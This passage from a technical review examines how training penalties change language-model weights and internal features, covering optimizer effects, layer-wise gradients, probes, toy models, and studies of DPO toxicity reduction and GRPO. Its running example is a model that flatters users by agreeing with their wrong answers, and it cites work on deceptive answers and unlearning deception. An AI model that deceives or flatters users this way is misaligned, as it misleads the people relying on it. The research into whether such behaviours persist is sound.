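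Penalties at high ratios probably produced the largest signals, since clipping does not stop them. Miao and colleagues cannot confirm this because they pool rewards and penalties in their measurements.

### Why gradient size is not update size

Most language model training uses the Adam optimizer, which keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and a running average s of their squares. Adam changes the weight by the learning rate times m/√s, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If every gradient in a matrix were 100 times smaller, m and √s would both shrink by that factor, and the updates would stay almost the same. A matrix with 1.5% of the head's gradient energy can therefore move as far as the head does.

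Adam's step size for a weight depends on how consistent the weight's gradients are and how they compare with its past gradients. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, gradients that vary randomly in sign produce typical steps of about 0.23 times the learning rate. A gradient much larger than all earlier ones produces a step of about 3.2 times the learning rate, and the running average carries much of its effect into later steps.

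This may help explain why the surge stayed in the head. The row of W for a rare token usually gets only tiny gradients, so a sudden large one stands out from the row's past gradients. Attention and feed-forward weights get sizable gradients from nearly every token, so the same event stands out less there. Miao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Adam can also change where the probability goes. Suppose the first step of training penalizes a single token and updates only the head. Adam then moves every weight by the full learning rate, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. All unpenalized rows change by the same vector, so their logits rise by the same amount and their probabilities keep their ratios, without any squeezing. Real batches combine many tokens, and Adam's running averages carry over from earlier steps, so training does not follow this pattern exactly. But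 the one-step formula for squeezing assumes plain gradient descent, and an optimizer that rescales each weight separately can weaken the effect.

### Two parts of the kernel

The split between the head and the earlier layers also affects how a penalty spreads to other contexts. Tomihari divides the empirical neural tangent kernel, which describes this spread, into two parts:

K(o, u) = (φ(o) · φ(u)) · I + W D(o) D(u)ᵀ Wᵀ.

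Here φ(o) is the final hidden state in context o, I is the identity matrix, and D(o) contains the derivatives of that hidden state with respect to the weights of the earlier layers. The first term, the representation part, comes from updates to the head, and the second, the gradient part, comes from updates to those earlier layers.

The representation part treats all tokens alike. Tomihari proves that if the hidden states for two contexts have a positive dot product, rewarding a token in one context through the head raises its log-probability in the other context more than any other token's. With the sign reversed, penalizing the token lowers its log-probability there more than any other token's. Hidden states for different prompts tended to point in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Updates to the head therefore distinguish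 poorly between contexts, and Tomihari argues that effective learning must rely on the gradient part.

An experiment with Pythia-2.8B supports this. One pass of reinforcement learning on the head alone barely raised the reward. Training all layers afterwards raised it faster than ordinary GRPO, but the hidden states moved about as far from their starting values as in an ordinary run, so training the head first did not protect the features. The learning rate in the first stage was very low (10⁻⁷), so the experiment is a limited test of what the head could learn by itself.

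Tomihari also tracked how far each group of weights had moved from its starting point, as a fraction of the distance it had moved by the end. The head was the fastest by this measure, but the measure doesn't show how far each group moved. A group that has moved 0.9 units out of a final 1 looks faster than one that has moved 50 out of a final 100. The head's overall norm stayed almost constant, but this doesn't show how far the head moved either, because a matrix can change direction without changing its norm.

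### Where the weights change

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, compared published 7-billion-parameter models before and after training and counted the weights that had changed by more than 0.00001. After reinforcement learning, most of the changed weights were in the intermediate layers, spread fairly evenly over depth, and few were in the head or the input embeddings. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the head substantially.

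Reinforcement learning appeared to leave many weights unchanged. In one Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained with GRPO, 86% of weights changed by less than the threshold, compared with 22% in a supervised model trained from the same starting point. *Do We Need Adam?*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning with plain gradient descent, cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning often changed only 5 to 20% of weights.

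However, the number of changed weights does not measure how far they moved. The models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which representable values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Rounding erases any change to such a weight smaller than 0.00006, or about 60 full Adam steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Counts therefore miss small changes to large weights. They can also understate the change to the head, since a large change to a few hundred of its many thousands of rows would barely affect the count.

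*PRISM* (2026) measured how far weight matrices moved during reinforcement learning in two model families, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H. Attention matrices moved furthest, followed by feed-forward matrices. Most of the movement happened in the first 200 to 400 of 960 steps.

Which weights an update changes may also depend more on the pretrained model than on the behavior that training targets. In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms repeatedly changed the same regions within the weight matrices. Wu and colleagues found that the updates of two models trained separately from the same starting point were nearly perpendicular in every layer. These findings are compatible because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions.

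All these comparisons combine the effects of rewards and penalties. Comparing weight changes layer by layer between Zhu and colleagues' reward-only and penalty-only models could help separate them. But the two runs would sample different responses as training went on, so a difference between layers might come from those responses rather than the sign of the update.

### Early, middle and late layers

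Among the layers before the head, which ones receive the largest gradients can depend on where the model normalizes. In *NormFormer*, Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) measured gradients at the start of pretraining in a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters. The early feed-forward layers received significantly larger gradients than the late ones when the model normalized before each sublayer (pre-norm), and the order was reversed when it normalized after each sublayer (post-norm).

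The residual stream makes the pre-norm result less surprising. An early layer's output reaches the head directly through the stream and indirectly through every later layer, so the error signal has more routes back to that layer. Because the measurements cover a small, barely trained model and leave out the head, they do not contradict the bound by Miao and colleagues, only the simpler idea that the signal fades steadily as it moves back.

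Weight changes affect behavior only through the activations they alter. After one plain gradient step of size η on M, the layer's output for another input x′ changes by

Δy = η · (Jᵀ E) · (x · x′).

If x and x′ are perpendicular, this output doesn't change, however large the weight change. Changes in earlier layers also alter the inputs to later ones, so a layer's activations can shift even when its own weights barely change.

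Activation patching results are consistent with the middle layers playing an important role. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, copied the hidden states of an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into the base model, one layer at a time. The base model's preference for the better of two responses increased most around layer 8 of 16. The evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of models and 80 pairs of responses, and the paper gives inconsistent accounts of how the tuned model was trained. The result also can't show which weights were responsible, because each layer's hidden states include the effects of weight changes in all earlier layers.

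Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, found that reinforcement learning changed the middle layers most in models that answer questions about images. They then repeated the training with one third of the layers frozen. The table gives scores in percent for text-only reasoning and for vision-to-reasoning alignment, which requires a correct answer both from an image and from a written description of it.

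| Training | Vision-to-reasoning alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21 | 26 |
| All layers trained | 29 | 34 |
| Early layers frozen | 31 | 36 |
| Middle layers frozen | 29 | 38 |
| Late layers frozen | 27 | 34 |

When Li and colleagues froze the late layers, the model reached the same reasoning score as the fully trained one and gained six of the eight points that full training added in alignment. The other layers could largely make up for the frozen ones, so the scores support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that changes to the middle and late layers are necessary for the gains.

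They also copied groups of layers from models trained with reinforcement learning into the versions from before that training. Copying the middle and late layers together improved both scores by 1 to 5 points in all three model families tested. But in one family, copying only the early layers raised the reasoning score by 19 points, while full reinforcement learning had raised it by only 2. Because scores can change that much, small differences between layer groups are weak evidence of where the improvement is.

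### Frozen heads, adapters and tied embeddings

Some training setups limit which layers a penalty can change. If developers freeze the head, the representation part of the kernel disappears, and every change in the logits must come from a change in the final hidden state. The head then cannot learn to gate the behavior, but a late layer still could, by blocking features that earlier layers continue to compute.

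Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small additions to selected matrices, usually in the attention and feed-forward parts. The head often has no such addition, so the penalty acts only through the earlier layers. Removing the additions restores the original network, including all its features.

Some models tie their embeddings, using one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to compute the logits, which blurs the distinction between the head and the earlier layers. The matrix's gradient is the sum of E hᵀ and a second term backpropagated through the whole network to the input. Lowering the logit of "Melbourne" by changing its row also changes the vector that the first layer receives whenever "Melbourne" appears in the input. Qwen3-4B, one of the models in which Miao and colleagues recorded the surge, ties its embeddings, so the surge in its head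 also changed its input embeddings.

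## When a penalized behavior's features should survive

Whether a feature survives a penalty depends on how the weight changes combine, so the size of each layer's gradient isn't enough to determine it. It also depends on what "survive" means, because probes, interventions and relearning tests measure different things and can disagree.

### Five claims about a feature

Suppose a model agrees with users' wrong answers whenever the system prompt (the developer's instructions) tells it to please them, and training penalizes this behavior until the model stops. A researcher might then make any of five claims about a feature behind the behavior.

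| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Some function of the activations, however complicated, recovers the property | Whether later layers can extract it |
| Decodable | A simple probe recovers the property on new examples | Whether the model uses it |
| Causally used | Changing the feature changes the output | Whether the original behavior depends on it |
| Quickly restored | A little further training brings the behavior back | Whether the feature was in the activations beforehand |
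| Absent | Thorough searches find nothing | Whether a better search would succeed |

Activations can encode a property that isn't linearly decodable. Suppose one activation is randomly +1 or −1, and a second has the same sign when the instruction is in the prompt and the opposite sign when it isn't. The product of the two shows whether the instruction is present, but no linear probe can classify every case correctly.

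A probe can also decode a property that the model doesn't use. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe with GRPO. Probes perfectly separated boards that can occur in legal play from boards that can't, yet the models answered the impossible boards with ordinary moves, and training had not rewarded them for doing anything else.

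Interpreting a behavior's quick restoration requires a comparison with a model that never had it, because a few training steps may teach the behavior from scratch. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, gave the same few deceptive examples to the original model and counted new false answers on questions it had previously answered honestly. This control is useful but imperfect, because the model may have been particularly resistant to lying on those questions.

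### Trigger features and plan features

A trigger feature represents something in the input that sets off the behavior, such as the instruction to please the user. A plan feature represents the behavior itself, such as agreement with the wrong answer, before the model writes it. The same trigger can lead to different plans, since the model may agree with the user on one question and correct them on the next.

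Decoding the trigger after a penalty is weak evidence that a learned feature survived, because the trigger is still in the input and even an untrained network passes on much of its input. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compares a trained molecule-generating network with a randomly initialized copy, using the same probes for chemical properties on 32,054 molecules. Training added almost nothing to the probes' accuracy, although only the trained network could generate useful molecules.

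To test for a plan, researchers need to hold the trigger fixed by using only prompts that contain it. They can record which prompts led to the bad behavior before the penalty and train a probe to predict that outcome. When Tang and Khanna tried this, the probe was barely better than chance, so it couldn't show whether a plan feature had survived. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, but the plan may form only later, as the model writes its reasoning.

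### Controls for probe evidence

Several controls can rule out less interesting reasons for a probe's success. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses three:

- Shuffling the training labels shows how well a probe does when the labels have no real connection to the activations.
- Projecting the activations onto 64 random features shows how much of the accuracy survives heavy compression.
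- Training a classifier on word frequencies shows how much the text alone gives away. The activations did not beat this baseline in every model and layer.

Testing a probe on altered inputs is stricter. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, distinguishes weak decodability, where a probe works on inputs like its training data, from strong decodability, where the same probe also works after the factors behind the property change. For the model that agreed with users, a researcher could reword the instruction, or keep its wording but reverse its meaning. A probe that had learned only the usual wording would fail these tests.

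After a penalty, reusing the old probe tests something different from training a new one. If the old probe still works, the model still represents the property in roughly the same direction. If only the new probe works, the information is still linearly available, but in a different direction.

None of these controls shows that the model uses the feature. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains how an unregularized probe, one with no penalty on large weights, can decode a quantity accurately along a direction that the model doesn't use. It recommends choosing the amount of regularization by testing how well interventions along the probe's direction work.

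Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured a gap of this kind in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They prompted the model to answer factual questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to break a truth probe down into features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

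Removing features that ranked highly in both the probe and sensitivity rankings flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones. This order is partly a result of the method, because the sensitivity ranking estimates each feature's effect on the answer. The gap was also smaller with sets of 23 features, averaging 10.5% against 5.9% over five samples of the data. But most of the features that the probe relied on had little effect on the answers, so a probe could keep working after a penalty by using features that never drove the penalized behavior.

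### The argument for survival

One reason to expect a penalized behavior's features to survive is that the loss depends only on the sampled tokens, their probabilities and a reward. Two networks with the same output probabilities therefore have the same loss, even if only one of them still has the feature.

This premise is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before answering. In an example from Tang and Khanna, the reasoning includes the correct answer but ends with a plan to affirm the user's wrong one. Penalizing the whole response also penalizes this plan, and may change the features that produced it.

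Changing the output head is also enough to reduce the loss. For a context with final hidden state h, subtracting c · h from the penalized token's row of the head lowers that token's logit by c|h|² and leaves every feature unchanged. The head can lower the logit selectively if some direction in the hidden state separates the penalized contexts from the others.

But gradient descent can change the features even when changing the head alone would be enough. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues prove in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that training a two-layer linear network changes the features while the head adapts, however small the learning rate. In their image classifiers, training a new head first and then the whole network changed the features 10 to 100 times less than training everything from the start. A language model already has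 a well-trained head when a penalty begins, which should limit changes to its features. However, Tomihari found no such protection from training the head first in a language model.

On-policy penalties also weaken once the behavior is rare, which limits further damage to the features, but the features may already have changed by then. Off-policy penalties may not weaken at all.

For supervised training, *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) shows that the average distance features move is at most a constant times the average length of the initial error signal. When the predictions are already nearly right, this signal is short and the features can hardly move. But a penalty on an output with probability p has an error signal of length at least 1 − p, which approaches one as the output becomes rare. The bound therefore doesn't similarly limit feature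 movement when a dataset keeps penalizing the same unlikely response.

A penalized behavior's features may survive because other rewarded behaviors use them too. For example, a model needs to recognize a wrong answer to correct it politely. A penalty that damaged this feature would also make the corrections worse, and rewards for good corrections would then strengthen the feature again. This protection works only if the training data include the other behavior. It is stronger for features that many tasks need, such as those for reading the system prompt, than for a plan to agree with a falsehood, which may have no other use.

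Finally, to avoid an output only in certain contexts, a model must detect those contexts. Identical final hidden states give identical probabilities, so a model that avoids an output in one context and still produces it in another must have different hidden states for the two. This requirement doesn't apply if training suppresses the output everywhere, which it could. It also applies only to the features that detect the trigger context, not to features that represent plans.

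Tang and Khanna found a related problem they call context blindness. They trained two models to answer under pressure as they would have answered without it. Deception nearly disappeared, but the models also followed harmless system-prompt instructions less often, and each kept only 2 of 30 secrets, down from 27 and 28. Adding ordinary system-prompt tasks to the training data largely prevented both losses. This training used target responses instead of penalties, and a penalty-based method did less damage. Probes could still decode the trigger from the context-blind models, so the models had largely stopped using information that remained available.

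### A two-layer example

In a network with only two weights, v and w, the same penalty can preserve a feature or reverse it, depending on the starting weights. Let x be 1 when a trigger is in the input and 0 when it isn't. The first layer computes a hidden value h = v · x, and the second computes the penalized output's logit, z = w · h. The only other output has a fixed logit of zero. As long as v isn't zero, h differs between inputs with and without the trigger, so the trigger is decodable from h.

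Suppose a penalty pushes z down with strength g, a positive number that depends only on the output probabilities. In the limit of very small steps, called gradient flow, the weights change at x = 1 by

dw/dt = −g · v and dv/dt = −g · w.

Each weight changes in proportion to the other, so the smaller weight changes faster. The rate of change of w² is 2w · dw/dt = −2gvw, and v² changes at the same rate, so w² − v² stays constant.

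*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves more generally that, for any differentiable loss, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared lengths of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, so the same rule holds for rewards and penalties. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) traces such laws to symmetries, such as the fact that doubling v and halving w leaves the output unchanged.

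The table follows two networks that start with the same logit of 2.

| Probability of the penalized output | Weights from w = 1, v = 2 | Weights from w = 2, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 (start) | w = 1, v = 2 | w = 2, v = 1 |
| 0.71 | w = 0.50, v = 1.80 | w = 1.80, v = 0.50 |
| 0.50 | w = 0, v = 1.73 | w = 1.73, v = 0 |
| 0.29 | w = −0.50, v = 1.80 | w = 1.80, v = −0.50 |
| 0.01 | w = −1.83, v = 2.52 | w = 2.52, v = −1.83 |

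In the first network, the readout w reaches zero while v is still 1.73, the square root of 3. Since v² always equals w² + 3, v cannot fall below 1.73. As the penalty continues, w becomes negative and v grows. The feature survives, but it now lowers the output's probability instead of raising it.

In the second network, the feature weight v reaches zero first. At that point h is zero with or without the trigger, so no probe on h can detect the trigger. Then v becomes negative and the trigger is decodable again. A probe trained before the penalty would now give the wrong answer, but a newly trained one would work perfectly. If h also contained some noise, the trigger would be hard to decode roughly while the output's probability fell from 0.71 to 0.29. A researcher who checked only then might conclude that training had erased the feature.

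Both networks have the same output probabilities throughout, so testing their outputs couldn't distinguish them. A relearning test couldn't distinguish them either. When the output's probability is 0.50, reversing the penalty raises the logit at a rate of g(w² + v²), or 3g, in both networks, although the trigger is decodable in only one. A new network with w = v = 0.1 would learn at 0.02g, 150 times more slowly. The behavior can therefore return quickly even if the feature is completely missing from the activations, because the large readout weight remains.

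The end point depends on the kind of loss. If the loss only drove the logit to zero, training would stop with the feature intact in the first network and gone in the second. A penalty on log-probability keeps pushing the logit past zero, which brings the feature back.

*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves the same model for a regression task, with layers that can have different learning rates. The conserved quantity is then w² times the feature layer's rate minus v² times the readout's rate. From w = 2, v = 1, the readout would reach zero first if its learning rate were more than four times the feature layer's. With equal learning rates and equal starting weights, both weights shrink toward zero together and the probability stalls near 0.50. In practice, small random differences between the weights would break this tie.

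### Weight decay, several inputs and nonlinearity

Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that a decay rate of λ multiplies the difference between the layers by exp(−2λt), so the two weights slowly become equal in size. If on-policy penalties continue with λ = 0.01, the feature remains because the suppression depends on it, and both example networks settle at a probability of about 1%, with weights of about 2.1 and opposite signs.

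A feature that no output uses has no such support and decays toward zero, though this would be very slow in language model training. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a typical decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient takes almost seven million steps to halve.

The conservation law also assumes very small steps. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that real steps add errors of order η². In the two-weight example, each step multiplies w² − v² by 1 − η²g², so ordinary steps bring the weights slightly closer in size but don't change which is larger. Adam departs further from the law because it tends to move both weights by the same amount. With Adam, the first network's readout would reach zero with v at 1 instead of 1.73, but the larger weight would still survive.

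The result can reverse when there are several inputs. Suppose v and x are vectors, and the same output is bad in one context and good in another. The two inputs are perpendicular unit vectors, and the network starts with w = 1 and h = 2 in both contexts. If rewards hold the logit at 2 in the good context, w can't reach zero, so h must fall to zero in the bad context to bring the logit there to zero. This happens even though the feature weights started larger than the readout. In the good context, h rises to about 2.74 while w falls to 0.73. The hidden value was the same in both contexts before training and now distinguishes them.

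Shared use can therefore help or harm a feature. If a different rewarded output uses h in the penalized context, its reward pushes v back up and helps preserve the feature. But if the penalized output is rewarded in other contexts, that reward protects the readout, so the feature has to change instead.

Training may also change a feature on only some inputs. Kumar and colleagues point out that training their linear network leaves the features unchanged for any input perpendicular to all the training inputs. A probe tested only on unrelated text could miss a large change in the penalized contexts.

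A rectified linear unit (ReLU) can make the loss of a feature permanent. It outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and the equations in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) show that the unit learns only from inputs that activate it. With h = max(0, v · x), the first network behaves as before because v stays positive. In the second, v reaches zero and the gradient stops, so the feature never returns and the probability stays at 0.50. A larger network could lower the probability through other units, and other inputs might reactivate this one.

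Kunin and colleagues also find that when a ReLU unit's incoming weights are much larger than its outgoing weights, training hardly changes the direction of the incoming weights. The unit keeps responding to the same inputs, but the strength of its contribution changes. This case is the nonlinear counterpart of the first network.

In a transformer, the residual stream can carry information about the trigger past a layer that no longer represents it, so a probe on a later layer may succeed even when v = 0. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) derives conservation laws for attention layers and shows that residual blocks have the same laws as they would without the skip connection. But most transformers normalize the hidden state just before the output head, so the simple law doesn't hold between the head and the layer before it. The example shows what can happen,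 but its numbers don't apply to a language model.

### Predictions

The argument and the example suggest that a feature is more likely to survive under these conditions:

- If a short on-policy run makes the behavior rare early, probes trained before the penalty should still work afterwards.
- If the final hidden state already separates penalized contexts from permitted ones, the head can do most of the work and the earlier features should move less.
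- If other rewarded outputs need the feature in the same contexts, it should stay causally used, and removing it should damage those outputs.
- If training includes contexts where the output is still wanted, trigger features should stay decodable and affect behavior. Plan features should survive less reliably.
- If the readout learns much faster than the earlier layers, or starts with much smaller weights, it should change first.

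Other conditions favor a change in the feature:

- If the head is frozen, or rewards in other contexts hold the readout in place, the hidden states should change in the penalized contexts. Old probes should fail there more often than new ones.
- If a fixed dataset keeps penalizing the behavior after it has become rare, features should keep moving after the visible behavior has stopped changing.
- If the penalty covers written reasoning as well as the final answer, plan features should change more than they do under a penalty on the answer alone.
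- If penalized units switch off on every training input, their features should stay lost unless training on new inputs reactivates them.
- If a feature has no remaining use, it should fade under weight decay, but only over runs far longer than most reinforcement learning.

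## What has been measured inside trained models

Researchers have compared the internals of models before and after training, but nearly always after training that combined rewards with penalties, so their results test the predictions above only indirectly. The results also address different senses in which a feature can survive, because some researchers compared weights, others trained probes, and others intervened on activations or tried to bring a behavior back.

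### Toxicity after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small 24-layer model, write less toxic text. Their dataset had 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The model wrote the preferred continuation on its own and the rejected one while a classifier steered it toward toxic language. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

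To locate toxicity in the model, they first trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations. It separated toxic from nontoxic internet comments with 94% accuracy. They then searched the feed-forward parts for weights that push activations in the probe's direction. With input x, a feed-forward part computes

Σ σ(k(i) · x) · v(i),

where the sum runs over its neurons. The key vector k(i) and the activation function σ determine how strongly neuron i responds, and the value vector v(i) is the direction that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Many of the value vectors closest to the probe's direction raise the logits of swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so these directions do affect the output.

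DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. All the model's weights, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original versions. A vector could still change by about 14% of its length at that similarity, but the average differences in norm were much smaller, at less than 0.001 for the output head and less than 0.00001 everywhere else. Because these are upper limits on absolute differences, they don't show how much of the suppression came from the head.

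The toxic neurons kept their weights but received different inputs. Small weight changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, after which the toxic neurons responded less strongly. Lee and colleagues then multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by 10, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458. Leaving bias terms aside, lengthening a key doesn't change the sign of its dot product with any input, so the edit must have worked mainly by strengthening the neurons where they still responded. Lee and colleagues instead describe it as enlarging the regions of activation space that trigger toxicity.

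This is good evidence that the toxic value vectors remained usable. It is weaker evidence about features in the activations, because the experiment did not test whether the trained model still represents an upcoming toxic continuation before writing it. DPO also rewarded the nontoxic continuations, so the small size of the weight changes can't be attributed to the penalties alone.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

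The return of toxicity shows that the toxic neurons can still produce it, but not that their weaker responses were the main reason it had fallen. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they were, using GPT-2 medium and three larger models. The researchers kept each original model's weights and set the activations of chosen neurons to their average values in the DPO-trained model. If those neurons explained the effect of DPO, this patch should have made the original model about as nontoxic as the trained one.

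The table shows toxicity scores before and after DPO, followed by the share of the reduction that two patches reproduced. One patch covered the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe. The other covered every feed-forward neuron whose contribution had moved away from toxicity during DPO.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons | All neurons that moved away from toxicity |
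|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The most toxic neurons therefore account for only about 2.5 to 24% of the reduction. Counting only neurons that promote recognizably toxic words left 3 to 59 neurons per model, which accounted for 0.4 to 20%. The share was largest in GPT-2 medium, the model Lee and colleagues had studied.

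Yang and colleagues dispute that DPO works mainly by suppressing a few toxic neurons, but not that it barely changes the weights. In all four models, the value vectors still had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with their original versions. Activations changed slightly throughout the feed-forward layers. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from the toxic direction, and the rest moved toward it. Random changes would also produce a roughly even split, so the reduction in toxicity is the net result of many changes that partly cancel.

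Patching only the neurons that moved away from toxicity removes this cancellation, so the patch can exceed 100% of DPO's effect. Yang and colleagues sort these neurons into four groups by whether the value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative. The groups cover every combination of the two signs, so the patch's success shows that the effect is widespread but does not show that the groups are natural units. The sorting also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When they used three directions in GPT-2 medium, many value vectors pointed toward toxicity along one and away from it along another.

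In another test, which did not rely on activations recorded after DPO, Yang and colleagues left the weights unchanged and shifted the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, always in the direction that should reduce toxicity. Toxicity fell at least as much as it had with DPO in all four models, with some loss on a measure of text quality. Tiny activation changes can therefore suppress a behavior if enough of them act in the direction that reduces it.

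The unchanged toxic neurons are therefore weaker evidence that upstream features survive DPO. They are a small part of what DPO acted on, and the features that lead the model toward a toxic continuation could have changed elsewhere. The results also don't fit gating by the output head alone, because the suppression was spread over tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons before the head.

### Tracking features through GRPO

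Sparse autoencoders can track many features at once, but autoencoders trained on different checkpoints learn different dictionaries, so their features can't be compared directly. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this with a method called Fixed-SAE Track, which trains a single autoencoder on activations pooled from the original model and its later checkpoints. Each of the autoencoder's 12,288 features is the same direction in the activations at every checkpoint.

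They applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they trained with GRPO on math problems for 600 steps. For each feature, they measured drift, the change in its average activation on the last token of the prompt. With a separate autoencoder for each layer, the largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output.

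The increase with depth is easier to interpret than the absolute values, because Du and colleagues list drifts of up to 0.81 for some of the same features when comparing training algorithms, without explaining the different scale. Some increase is expected, because the residual stream at a late layer contains the changes made by all earlier layers. The overlap between the features active in the original model and those active at the end fell to 0.716, where 1 would mean identical sets, so the changes were gradual but not negligible.

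A larger limitation is that the autoencoder left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained. A feature could disappear from that part without affecting any of the measurements. Like an old probe, the fixed dictionary would also miss a property that had moved to another direction.

Most of the features that became stronger concerned format, such as paragraph breaks, mathematical notation and the start of a new reasoning step. To test whether these features affect the answers, Du and colleagues added the features' directions to the original model's activations at layer 27. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after GRPO. Accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%, a difference that could be due to chance in a test of this size. The amplified features thus explain much of the improvement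 in format, and the original model could already use them.

The weakened features are more relevant to penalties. In the main model, they responded to names and units in the problem, connecting phrases and heavy formatting. In a mathematics model without instruction training, they responded to malformed characters, stray computer code and endless blank lines, all output that a checker would mark as wrong. The weakened features also overlapped more across algorithms than the strengthened ones did. Between GRPO and REINFORCE, the overlap was 0.61 for the most weakened features and 0.28 for the most strengthened. But GRPO can weaken a feature by rewarding responses without it as well as by penalizing responses with it, and Du and colleagues did not separate these effects.

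In one of their runs, the model's responses to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because it had learned to give only the final answer. On problems from other sets, the same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length, and a group of features involved in arithmetic stayed active. Removing this group from a trained model lowered accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, so the model was using those features. However, results from other problems don't show whether, on the training problems, the model still computed the steps it no longer wrote down.

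### Features unique to the original model

If training destroyed many features, directly comparing the original and trained models should reveal features that only the original has. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for such features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of two models with one shared dictionary. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. If the trained model's vector is close to zero, the feature belongs almost entirely to the original model. Vectors of similar length indicate a shared feature.

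Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning. In every case, the original and trained models shared most features. After supervised fine-tuning, many features were specific to the trained model, and a noticeable number existed only in the original. Reinforcement learning left very few of either kind, even though it raised the smaller model's score on 500 competition problems from 26% to 77%.

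This supports the view that ordinary reinforcement learning keeps most of a model's features, at least in the sense that the activations still contain them. It is less informative about a particular penalized behavior, because the features behind one recurring mistake could be among the few that changed or among those too rare for the crosscoder to learn. Shi and colleagues also trained on rewards and penalties together, so their comparison with supervised fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of negative updates.

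### Concepts in a solved game

Nagar and Tan followed a fixed set of concepts through GRPO training in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used tic-tac-toe because researchers can enumerate every position and calculate the best moves, whereas a language model that solves mathematics problems may use thousands of concepts, which no one can list in full. The concepts they followed included whose turn it is, how far the game has progressed, whether the player must block a threat, and which boards are rotations or reflections of one another.

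The original models chose a best move in at most 8% of positions, even when the researchers forced them to use the correct answer format, while the trained models did so in 27 to 76%. But probes on the middle layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored almost the same before and after training. Nagar and Tan scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes for whose turn it was and for the stage of the game scored 1.000 both times. Scores for the harder concepts started between 0.68 and 0.87, and none changed by more than 0.005.

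Nagar and Tan conclude that training changed how prominent these concepts were without adding or removing information about them. They projected the activations onto a two-dimensional map and measured how well each concept separated the boards along the map's main axis, using an F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. At layer 12 of 28, training lowered the F-statistic for whose turn it was from 5,285 to 316 and raised the one for game progression from 274 to 2,330. In the trained model, the boards were again strongly separated by turn at layers 18 and 24.

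The probe results are more dependable than the t-SNE map, which is designed to keep nearby points together and can distort larger distances. A concept may therefore stop lining up with the map's main axis without becoming harder to decode. A probe would also have missed this reorganization, because its score was already perfect.

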